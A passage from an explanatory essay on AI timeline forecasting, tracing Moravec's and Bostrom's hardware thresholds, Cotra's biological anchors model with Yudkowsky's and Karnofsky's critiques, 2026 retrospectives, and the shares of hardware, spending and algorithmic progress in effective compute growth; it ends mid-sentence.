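Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and used doubling times of 12 and 18 months. This put the lower threshold between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Moravec's date for the same lower threshold was roughly twenty years later. The whole difference comes from the budget, since Bostrom asked about the best machine in the world and Moravec about a $1,000 computer. Bostrom allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get access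 to such a supercomputer.

Ray Kurzweil settled on 10^16 calculations per second in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, compared Kurzweil's figure with Moravec's and with three much higher ones from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. The table applies the dating formula to a $1,000 computer, starting from Moravec's 119 MIPS in 1997 and counting one instruction as one operation.

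| Operations per second | Origin of the estimate | Date with 12-month doubling | Date with 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec in 1988 | 2013 | 2022 |
| 10^14 | Moravec in 1998 | 2017 | 2027 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 2023 | 2036 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, upper estimate | 2027 | 2041 |
| 10^18 | Simulating the brain as a network of firing neurons | 2030 | 2046 |
| 10^22 | Simulating the electrical behaviour of its cells | 2043 | 2066 |
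| 10^25 | Simulating its chemistry as well | 2053 | 2081 |

The highest threshold is a trillion times the lowest, but the dates are only 40 to 60 years apart because they depend on the logarithm of the threshold. The forecast is not much use for planning, since it allows any year from 2013 to 2081, even though the logarithm makes the method look robust.

These forecasters disagreed less about hardware than about how the software would arrive. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over thirty years, productivity would grow 32-fold and price-performance a billionfold. He expected the missing knowledge to come from neuroscience, with detailed models of all the brain's regions within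 thirty years. Bostrom also looked to neuroscience, and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for its basic principles. Neither had a trend comparable to the one in processor prices to support these figures.

The threshold may also lie well below anything in the table. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a writer on AI risk, argued in an invented dialogue with Moravec that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses. He reasoned that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a fast chip could do one step at a time with less computation. He added that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. The speed argument bears directly on the number of operations, but the energy argument is weaker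 because a brain could waste energy on every signal and still use those signals efficiently.

If Yudkowsky is right, no measurement of the brain will determine the minimum computation needed for strong AI. The brain would show only that some amount is enough.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

The same dialogue opens with Moravec presenting his 1988 book *Mind Children* and announcing strong AI for around 2010. Other critics have read the book the same way. Defenders point out that its dates depend on the price of the computer. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

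The defenders have the better case. The book's forecast of human equivalence in forty years points to 2028. Moravec's later accounts give the same date but a different price. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) wrote that he had predicted in the earlier book that $10,000 computers would reach human-like performance in forty years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely, so he never expected researchers to use the 2010 machine.

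Moravec's earlier work, which he describes in the same two accounts, was more open to criticism. In the 1970s he argued that a crash programme costing billions of dollars might produce a human-like machine in as little as ten years.

| Year of forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | Crash programme costing billions | Late 1980s at the earliest |
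| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10^14 | Personal computer | 2029 to 2039 |
| 2008 | 10^14 | Personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold twice, first when he replaced a count of switching operations with the retina calculation, and again when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The date he forecast for a personal computer to match the brain hardly changed, because computers had meanwhile begun to improve faster.

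The last row comes from *Rise of the Robots* (2008), a Scientific American article by Moravec that the magazine put on its website in 2009. Moravec wrote that personal computers would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the brain, and that a robot with human intellectual abilities would arrive by 2040. Grace took this as a delay, apparently caused by costs falling more slowly.

But the article was an update of one from 1999, also called *Rise of the Robots*, in which Moravec had allowed 30 or 40 years from then. The end of the range therefore moved one year closer. He did write that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, but he was describing the price of the computers in robots. Researchers were now spending the same money on faster machines.

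The two versions also give different estimates of the computing power that robots need. In 1999, Moravec thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of a guppy, would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. By 2008 home computers had passed that level but such robots were still rare, and he had raised the guppy figure to 10,000 MIPS. He also raised the requirement for a "lizardlike" household robot, due in 2010 in both versions, from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS. His figures for a mouse, a monkey and a human stayed the same. He raised only the estimates that experience could test, which suggests that the human figure may also be too low. Raising it tenfold would delay the forecast by about five years at an 18-month doubling time.

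### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec noted that it cost about $6 million. His 1988 forecast of a $10 million machine before 2010 had therefore come true years early. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the higher threshold of 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, within the range that Bostrom had given.

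Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 computer with 100 million MIPS in the 2020s looks about right, though a different benchmark could move the date by several years. In 2015, Grace put the price of hardware at about $3 for a billion floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second. She converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS to roughly 30 trillion of these operations per second, which would have cost about $90,000. She also estimated that prices fell tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $1,000 in 2023. Epoch AI found a slower rate for AI chips, 49% more performance per dollar each year, and at that rate the cost would reach $1,000 in 2026.

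Grace thought $1,000 was the wrong standard, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million to an employer. So she compared the hourly cost of the hardware with human wages. The last column of the table extends her prices to 2026 at Epoch AI's rate, which lowers them about 80-fold.

| Threshold, operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 | Projected cost per hour in 2026 |
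|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | $3 | 4 cents |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | $12 |
| 10^18 (firing neurons) | $100,000 | $1,250 |
| 10^22 (electrical behaviour) | $1 billion | $12 million |
| 10^25 (chemistry) | $1 trillion | $12 billion |

Hardware that met Moravec's threshold became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, and hardware that met Kurzweil's did so in the early 2020s.

### What AI could do by then

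Strong AI did not arrive with the first computers to pass Moravec's threshold. When Blue Gene/L passed it, Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years, and he wrote much the same in 2008. He added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. In 2015, Grace observed that if Moravec's estimate were right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun.

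Either the brain needs more computation than Moravec thought, or the software was late. He had described a test of his assumption in Scientific American. If it was wrong, robots would still lack some human or animal skills even after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. He thought scientists would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. But robots could also fail because his estimate of the power needed was too low, so anyone who sees one fail can still argue that it needs a bigger computer.

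Judged by the $1,000 date, the forecast looks much better, because AI was advancing very quickly in the 2020s. However, the leading systems of that decade learned on data centres full of chips, at a cost far beyond $1,000. Moravec's 1998 paper had suggested a similar arrangement, in which supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer would do the learning and manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheap machines. But his threshold covers only a mind that has already learned. Unlike later forecasters, he did not estimate the total computation needed for learning.

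The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec had predicted. He expected robots to develop roughly as animals had, with a lizard's sense of space in 2010, then a mouse's ability to learn, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning. The lizard-like household robot did not appear on time, and by 2026 programs were much better at mathematics than robots were at housework.

A metaphor in the 1998 paper was a better guide than this schedule. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

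### How reliable such forecasts are

Moravec's forecast is one of many dated predictions about AI, which disagree so widely that most must be wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. The predictions showed no sign of converging over time.

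More than a third of the forecasters placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts both did this, as did the forecasters whose dates had already passed. People in very different decades kept arriving at the same gap, which suggests that they were choosing a comfortable distance rather than responding to evidence about AI.

Moravec does not fit the pattern especially well. In both 1988 and 1998, he predicted human-like competence in about forty years, well beyond the usual 15 to 25. His date for competence did move later, from about 2028 to about 2038, but his date for the hardware, which he had tied to prices, stayed roughly the same.

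Armstrong and colleagues regarded Moore's law as a well-supported trend that would probably have held even if history had gone somewhat differently. They saw weaker evidence for forecasts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, because forecasters rely on personal judgement to choose that threshold. Experts judge best when they get quick feedback, and nobody had built a strong AI against which to check an estimate.

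Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that will succeed with enough effort and money, and its pace is fairly predictable. Insight requires a new idea, which may come at any time. Most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that grind is enough. They used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs insight, and asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve it. If computers can supply some of the insights, a hardware trend may be a better guide to such problems than it was in 2014, though it still doesn't give a date for any one of them.

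Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, with the rest unclassifiable. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was impressive for specific claims made ten years ahead. Assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, and later 127 of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential trends deserved more trust than his judgement.

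## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Moravec estimated how much computation a trained mind needs to run. Training a neural network takes far more, because the network has to work through an enormous number of examples. In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, completed a draft forecast based on the computation needed for training. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) compared this amount with the computation done by several natural processes, from one human brain growing up to the whole evolution of animals with neurons. Cotra called these comparisons anchors, gave each a probability, and used these to calculate a probability of transformative AI (TAI) for each year.

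Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her work, Cotra asked when an AI project could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it.

Transformative AI differs from strong AI. A model that automated most scientific research would be transformative even if it could not cook a meal or understand a joke. If a machine with every human ability cost more to run than the people it replaced, it might not be transformative.

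Cotra's model estimates when training becomes affordable, which may not be when anyone succeeds. She expected it to overstate the chances of success in the first few years, when regulation or other obstacles might delay projects, and to understate them in the long run, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

### How much compute training takes

For her main anchors, Cotra estimated training compute, the total number of operations needed to train one model, with the formula

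training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. For a reader, that is three or four words. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 operations a second, and she multiplied it by ten because engineers might design networks less well than nature.
- P is the number of parameters. She put it at about 3 × 10^14, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in the large networks of 2020.
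- K × P^α is the number of data points. It comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. Cotra used an exponent α of 0.8, and her median was 22 trillion data points, according to comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.
- H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

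The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. For a model that answers customers' calls, the horizon is at most the length of a call, and probably much shorter, since most of what it has to learn is how to produce sensible English. A model that plans research projects might not get feedback for years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible.

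Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, called this the most contentious part of the analysis among its technical reviewers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He noted that many long tasks can be split into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays.

The middle of Cotra's three horizon ranges runs from 1,000 to a million seconds, with a midpoint on a logarithmic scale of about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying 10^16 operations by 32,000 seconds and 22 trillion data points gives 7 × 10^33. Her central figure is about four times higher, probably because she shifted probability away from the lowest estimates.

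| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
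| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

Estimating the biological anchors takes a good deal of judgement. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 by the age of 32. Cotra set her median for the lifetime anchor 10,000 times higher, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a low threshold would imply that existing AI projects were already close to success. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

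Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it did not fit what researchers knew about deep learning. A network trained with so little computation would have to be thousands of times smaller than she expected and learn from data points only seconds long. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* objects that this reasoning does not apply to an algorithm that learns the way the brain does. Nobody had such an algorithm in 2020, so the right weight for the anchor depends on how likely researchers are to find one.

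### From operations to years

Cotra combined the anchors with three trends:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

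Let S(Y) be the dollars available in year Y and B(Y) the operations that a dollar buys. Let A(Y) be the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Their product is the effective compute, E(Y). If anchor i has weight w(i) and requires C(i) operations with 2020 methods, the probability that training is affordable by year Y is

the sum over all anchors of w(i) × P(C(i) ≤ E(Y))

Each C(i) is uncertain, and the limits on algorithmic progress make E(Y) slightly different for each anchor. The resulting probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

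A simplified projection for the medium-horizon anchor starts with Cotra's estimate of 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020. It assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for training at the same rate, and that the budget is $1 billion in 2025.

1. By 2025, a dollar buys four times as many operations as in 2020, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
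2. Algorithms are also four times as efficient, which makes this equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 operations with 2020 methods.
3. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34, which is about 19 million times as much, or 24 doublings.
4. Each year adds half a doubling from spending, 0.4 from prices and 0.4 from algorithms, or 1.3 in total. The 24 doublings would take almost 19 years.
5. Around 2042, spending reaches about $400 billion, its limit if the American economy grows 3% a year. The last doublings therefore take longer, and training becomes affordable in 2044.

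The same steps give 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for the short horizon, 2039 for the genome, 2054 for the long horizon and 2070 for evolution. These calculations leave out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, so they put the later dates too early. In her full model, the computation required by the evolution anchor had only about a 50% chance of becoming affordable this century.

The next table changes one input of the medium-horizon path at a time.

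| Change | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2044 | |
| Spending doubles every year after 2025 | 2044 | None |
| Prices halve every 1.7 years | 2040 | 4 years earlier |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months | 2038 | 6 years earlier |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 2032 | 12 years earlier |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 7 years earlier |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 10 years later |

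Doubling the growth rate of spending makes no difference here, because spending reaches its limit sooner but the project still has to wait for better hardware and algorithms. Going from the short horizon to the long one moves the date by 17 years, which supports Cotra's view that the horizon was the biggest uncertainty. Of the three trends, algorithmic progress has the largest effect, though she had studied it the least.

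### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier. In 2020 she had given transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. She now gave it a 35% chance by 2036, with 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The main reason was that she had chosen an easier target. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such a model might not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which made short horizons more plausible. Part of the ten-year shift in her median therefore reflects the change of target, although she would say that the two targets are only a short time apart.

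She also corrected her starting estimate of computing prices. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which brings the simplified path forward by about three years.

A new scaling law, known as Chinchilla, had the opposite effect. It implied that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, so a model ten times as large needs ten times the data, where Cotra's exponent had implied 6.3 times. This raised the compute needed to train a brain-sized network, which would delay the forecast. A discovery about how to train networks more efficiently had this effect only because Cotra had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain. One commenter on the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that an animal can hardly double the data it learns from without living twice as long, so evolution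 may have made brains larger than an artificial network with plenty of data would need to be.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his invented dialogue moves on from Moravec to an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman, who defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky compares such forecasts to his joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew this law was exactly true, we couldn't work out when the world would end, because we don't know what IQ it takes today.

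He argued that the date of strong AI depends on the available compute, on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. If C(t) is the available compute and k(t) the state of knowledge, strong AI becomes possible when

C(t) ≥ C*(k(t))

Forecasters can plot C(t). They have no comparable graph of k(t), and know almost nothing about the function C*.

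Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute required. Yudkowsky replied that researchers replace old methods with ones that use compute differently, rather than just making the old ones more efficient. If a smooth multiplier described this properly, a program using 2006 Go methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute should have been able to play at a professional level. The record of computer Go supports him, since extra hardware alone would probably not have brought the older programs to AlphaGo's level.

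He also thought it was a mistake to treat the estimate for brain-sized networks as equally likely to be too high or too low. As knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less and less computation, so any errors were likely to be overestimates. In 1960 the most efficient known way might have been to rerun evolution on a computer. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which is far more efficient and adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

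There is some tension in Yudkowsky's position. He doubted that a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods would reach human ability at all, in which case the estimate could be far too low. When the spokesman in the dialogue points this out, Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He then says that the calculation gives very little information about the date, and that he expects strong AI sooner for other reasons.

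### Bounding the date

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that Cotra had never assumed that transformative AI would come from deep learning. Once an AI project can afford the expensive method, he argued, it can use either that method or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date. He had already made this argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

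This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new methods. It also weakens the comparison with mad science, because the joke depends on our knowing nothing about the threshold. Suppose that the cleverest would-be destroyer has an IQ of 160 and that the minimum needed today is between 170 and 230. The danger would then arrive in 15 to 105 years, which is a wide range but still useful to know. Cotra's anchors give a similarly useful range for compute, if that range is roughly right.

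But the limit holds only if the compute-heavy method works. Yudkowsky expected larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the existing methods would probably succeed. Later models went well past the level at which Yudkowsky expected progress to stop, so Karnofsky's assumption looks better than it did in 2021. But those models also gained from new methods, such as doing more computation while working out an answer, so not all of their progress supports his assumption.

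The evolution anchor would be the safest limit on the date of strong AI, because Karnofsky only has to assume that researchers can use computation at least as efficiently as natural selection did. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objected that even this assumes the researchers' search is comparable to evolution's. In any case, the method may still be unaffordable in 2100, so it does not limit the date very much.

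An upper limit also doesn't restrict how early strong AI could come, so it cannot justify a median of 2050. Cotra knew that possible routes needing less compute made her estimates too late. She thought other problems made them too early, and judged the result best read as a "rough central estimate". She had no calculation to show that the two kinds of error were about equal. Yudkowsky's objection therefore succeeds against the median, but it is much weaker against the claim that transformative AI was likely this century.

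Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody expects strong AI to arrive when computers can run on 20 watts. He thought counting operations was no better as a way to forecast it. Karnofsky replied that he would take power seriously if AI had improved steadily with the power it used. AI had improved that way with computation, which makes computation the more reasonable measure.

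Yudkowsky also mentioned Platt's law, a half-joking observation that people always predict that strong AI is thirty years away. The exact match with Cotra's date of 2050 looked suspicious, but her revised median of 2040 was only 18 years away. Karnofsky's median was about forty years away, which did not fit the law either, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within fifteen years.

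### The forecast in 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten in early 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements. It draws on an analysis by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI. The table adds Epoch AI's figures for AI chips and the spending growth implied by its sales data.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's model | Measured |
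|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.32 times | 1.49 times, for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 |
| Spending from 2025 | 1.41 times, on the largest training run | About 1.7 times, on all AI chips |
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's figure of 3.6 times a year for growth in training compute must describe the early period of rapidly rising spending, since her later trends amount to only about 2.5 times a year. Her forecasts for hardware and spending were fairly close. Training compute grew somewhat faster than she expected, partly because companies also trained their models for longer, a factor her model left out.

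Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress. Over six years, the difference between growth of 10.7 times a year and 3.6 times a year compounds to a factor of about 700, or more than nine doublings. That equals seven years of progress at the pace she assumed for the years after 2025.

She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match the network AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like that one but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Her argument was sensible, but she should have assumed a faster rate. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and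 matching AlexNet had become easy.

A later version of the model predicted AGI in 2030 when Crox put in the measured growth rates. The simplified path above gives 2032 with faster algorithms alone. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had identified the underlying weakness some years earlier. Cotra used probability distributions for the compute threshold but single values for price and algorithmic trends, so the model understated the uncertainty about how fast effective compute would grow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters in 2026 considered most likely.

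Alexander found that Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates, but so far for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky had expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Instead, by early 2026, deep learning had improved faster than Cotra assumed. This doesn't show that her thresholds were right, because nobody had yet trained a model that clearly met her definition. If the figure of 10^34 operations is a hundred times too high or too low, the date calculated from the corrected growth rates will be precise but still based on a wrong threshold.

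### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's 2020 model treated algorithmic progress as a fixed trend, whatever AI could do. Her 2022 revision suggested making it depend on the effort that goes into research, including work done by AI. In simplified form, the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency becomes

g × s

where g is the rate that human researchers would achieve alone and s is how many times faster they work with AI. More effective compute produces better AI, which raises s, and effective compute then grows faster still. Cotra gave an example in which researchers are ten years from a model that can do science. If they acquire AI that makes their work ten times faster, the wait falls to one year.

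In 2023, Tom Davidson built a feedback of this kind into an updated version of the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Alexander, the feedback had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026, so it cannot explain why progress was already ahead of Cotra's forecast.

The AI Futures Model replaces the biological threshold as well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the model's original version predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI that the leading AI company would rather keep using to write code than keep its human software engineers. The forecasters estimated how much effective compute this would take by using data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. This length, which METR calls a time horizon, is different from Cotra's horizon, which concerns how quickly a model gets feedback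 in training, and a model trained on short tasks may well be able to complete long ones.

This ties the threshold to the performance of real AI systems, which is an improvement on comparing them with worms and brains. Someone still has to decide how long a task an automated coder must handle. The team guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously accelerate its own development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, one member of the team expected full automation of coding in 2029 and another in the early 2030s.

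A commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* compared her framework to a climate model and urged other forecasters to keep its structure but use their own numbers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the central estimates for AGI from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They wanted independent researchers to test these models as rigorously as others test climate models. Climate modellers can check their forecasts against later temperatures, but Sarma and colleagues noted that AGI forecasters still lacked resolved forecasts to calibrate their methods.

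## What drove the growth of large neural networks

Cotra's forecast combines three trends: the price of computation, spending, and algorithmic efficiency. Only the first is Moore's law in the loose sense. By the usual accounting, the falling price of computation has supplied between a tenth and a sixth of the growth in effective compute since AlexNet in 2012. More recent experiments suggest that this share understates hardware's contribution, because some of the best software ideas help only on large computers.

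### Scaling laws

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers measure how well it predicts by its loss. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, the loss for that word is −ln(p). The model's loss L is the average over many words of unseen text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

When researchers train networks of increasing size, the loss falls smoothly as compute grows. They describe the pattern with a scaling law:

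L = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss.

If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

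The exponent varies between studies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.093 to small modern networks. They cite 0.154 from the Chinchilla study, which used different text and split it into tokens differently. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute at the first value and 90 times at the second.

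At any of these values, compute has to grow exponentially for the reducible loss to fall by the same percentage every year. If a developer instead starts with one unit of compute and adds one more each year, the first tenfold increase takes nine years and the next takes ninety, although each reduces the reducible loss by the same percentage.

Scaling laws are better for predicting the next model's loss than for predicting when strong AI will arrive, because nobody knows what loss a strong AI would have or whether low loss alone would be enough.

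### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Because the three trends multiply, their shares of the growth in effective compute have to be worked out in logarithms. A factor that grows f-fold while the total grows F-fold supplies

ln(f) / ln(F)

of the growth.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these give 11.25-fold annual growth, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. On a logarithmic scale, compute per dollar accounts for 17% of the growth, or 18% if the rounded total is used. Compute per dollar and spending together give 3.75-fold growth, close to their separate estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year.

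Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, not counting improvements in algorithms.

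Older studies give similar results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This multiplies OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold gain from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2023, with a roughly million-fold increase in compute multiplied by a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms.

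The table gives each factor's growth, with its share of the total in brackets. Ho and colleagues did not separate hardware from spending, so the split between the two assumes that price-performance grew 1.5-fold a year. The last row uses a best guess from Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Price-performance | Spending | Algorithmic efficiency |
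|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012 to 2018 | 7 (12%) | 43,000 (67%) | 25 (20%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2014 to 2023 | 38 (15%) | 26,000 (43%) | 22,000 (42%) |
| Genewein and colleagues, per year | 1.5 (17%) | 2.5 (38%) | 3 (45%) |
| Epoch AI, per year, with efficiency tripling | 1.49 (15%) | 3.5 (46%) | 3 (40%) |
| Epoch AI, per year, with efficiency growing tenfold | 1.49 (10%) | 3.5 (32%) | 10 (58%) |

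The spending column includes some engineering and longer training runs. Hernandez and Brown label it money and parallelization, because a developer who can afford ten thousand chips still has to make them work together on one network. According to Epoch AI, leading developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

The one-sixth share understates how much cheaper chips mattered. GPT-4's final training run, in 2022, used about $40 million of compute, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. If price-performance grew 1.5-fold a year, the same computation would have cost about $1 billion in 2014. OpenAI might well not have paid that much for an experiment. Some of the growth in spending therefore happened because chips had become cheaper, although the table counts all of it under spending.

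### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve: 8 months, 6 months and 7½ months. These estimates agree less than they seem to, because the first comes from a statistical fit to past models, the second is a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of using models rather than the compute needed to train them.

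Hernandez and Brown used the most direct method to measure gains in image recognition. They trained newer networks until each matched AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images, and counted the operations this took. They found a 44-fold gain, which was Cotra's main source, compared with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would have given over the same period.

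Small choices affected this result. Changing how quickly the networks adjusted their weights during training often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown still thought their method underestimated progress, because it starts from AlexNet and so leaves out the advance AlexNet itself represented.

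Ho and colleagues could not retrain a decade of language models, so they collected published results for 231 of them. They began with a scaling law that treats the size of the network and the amount of text separately:

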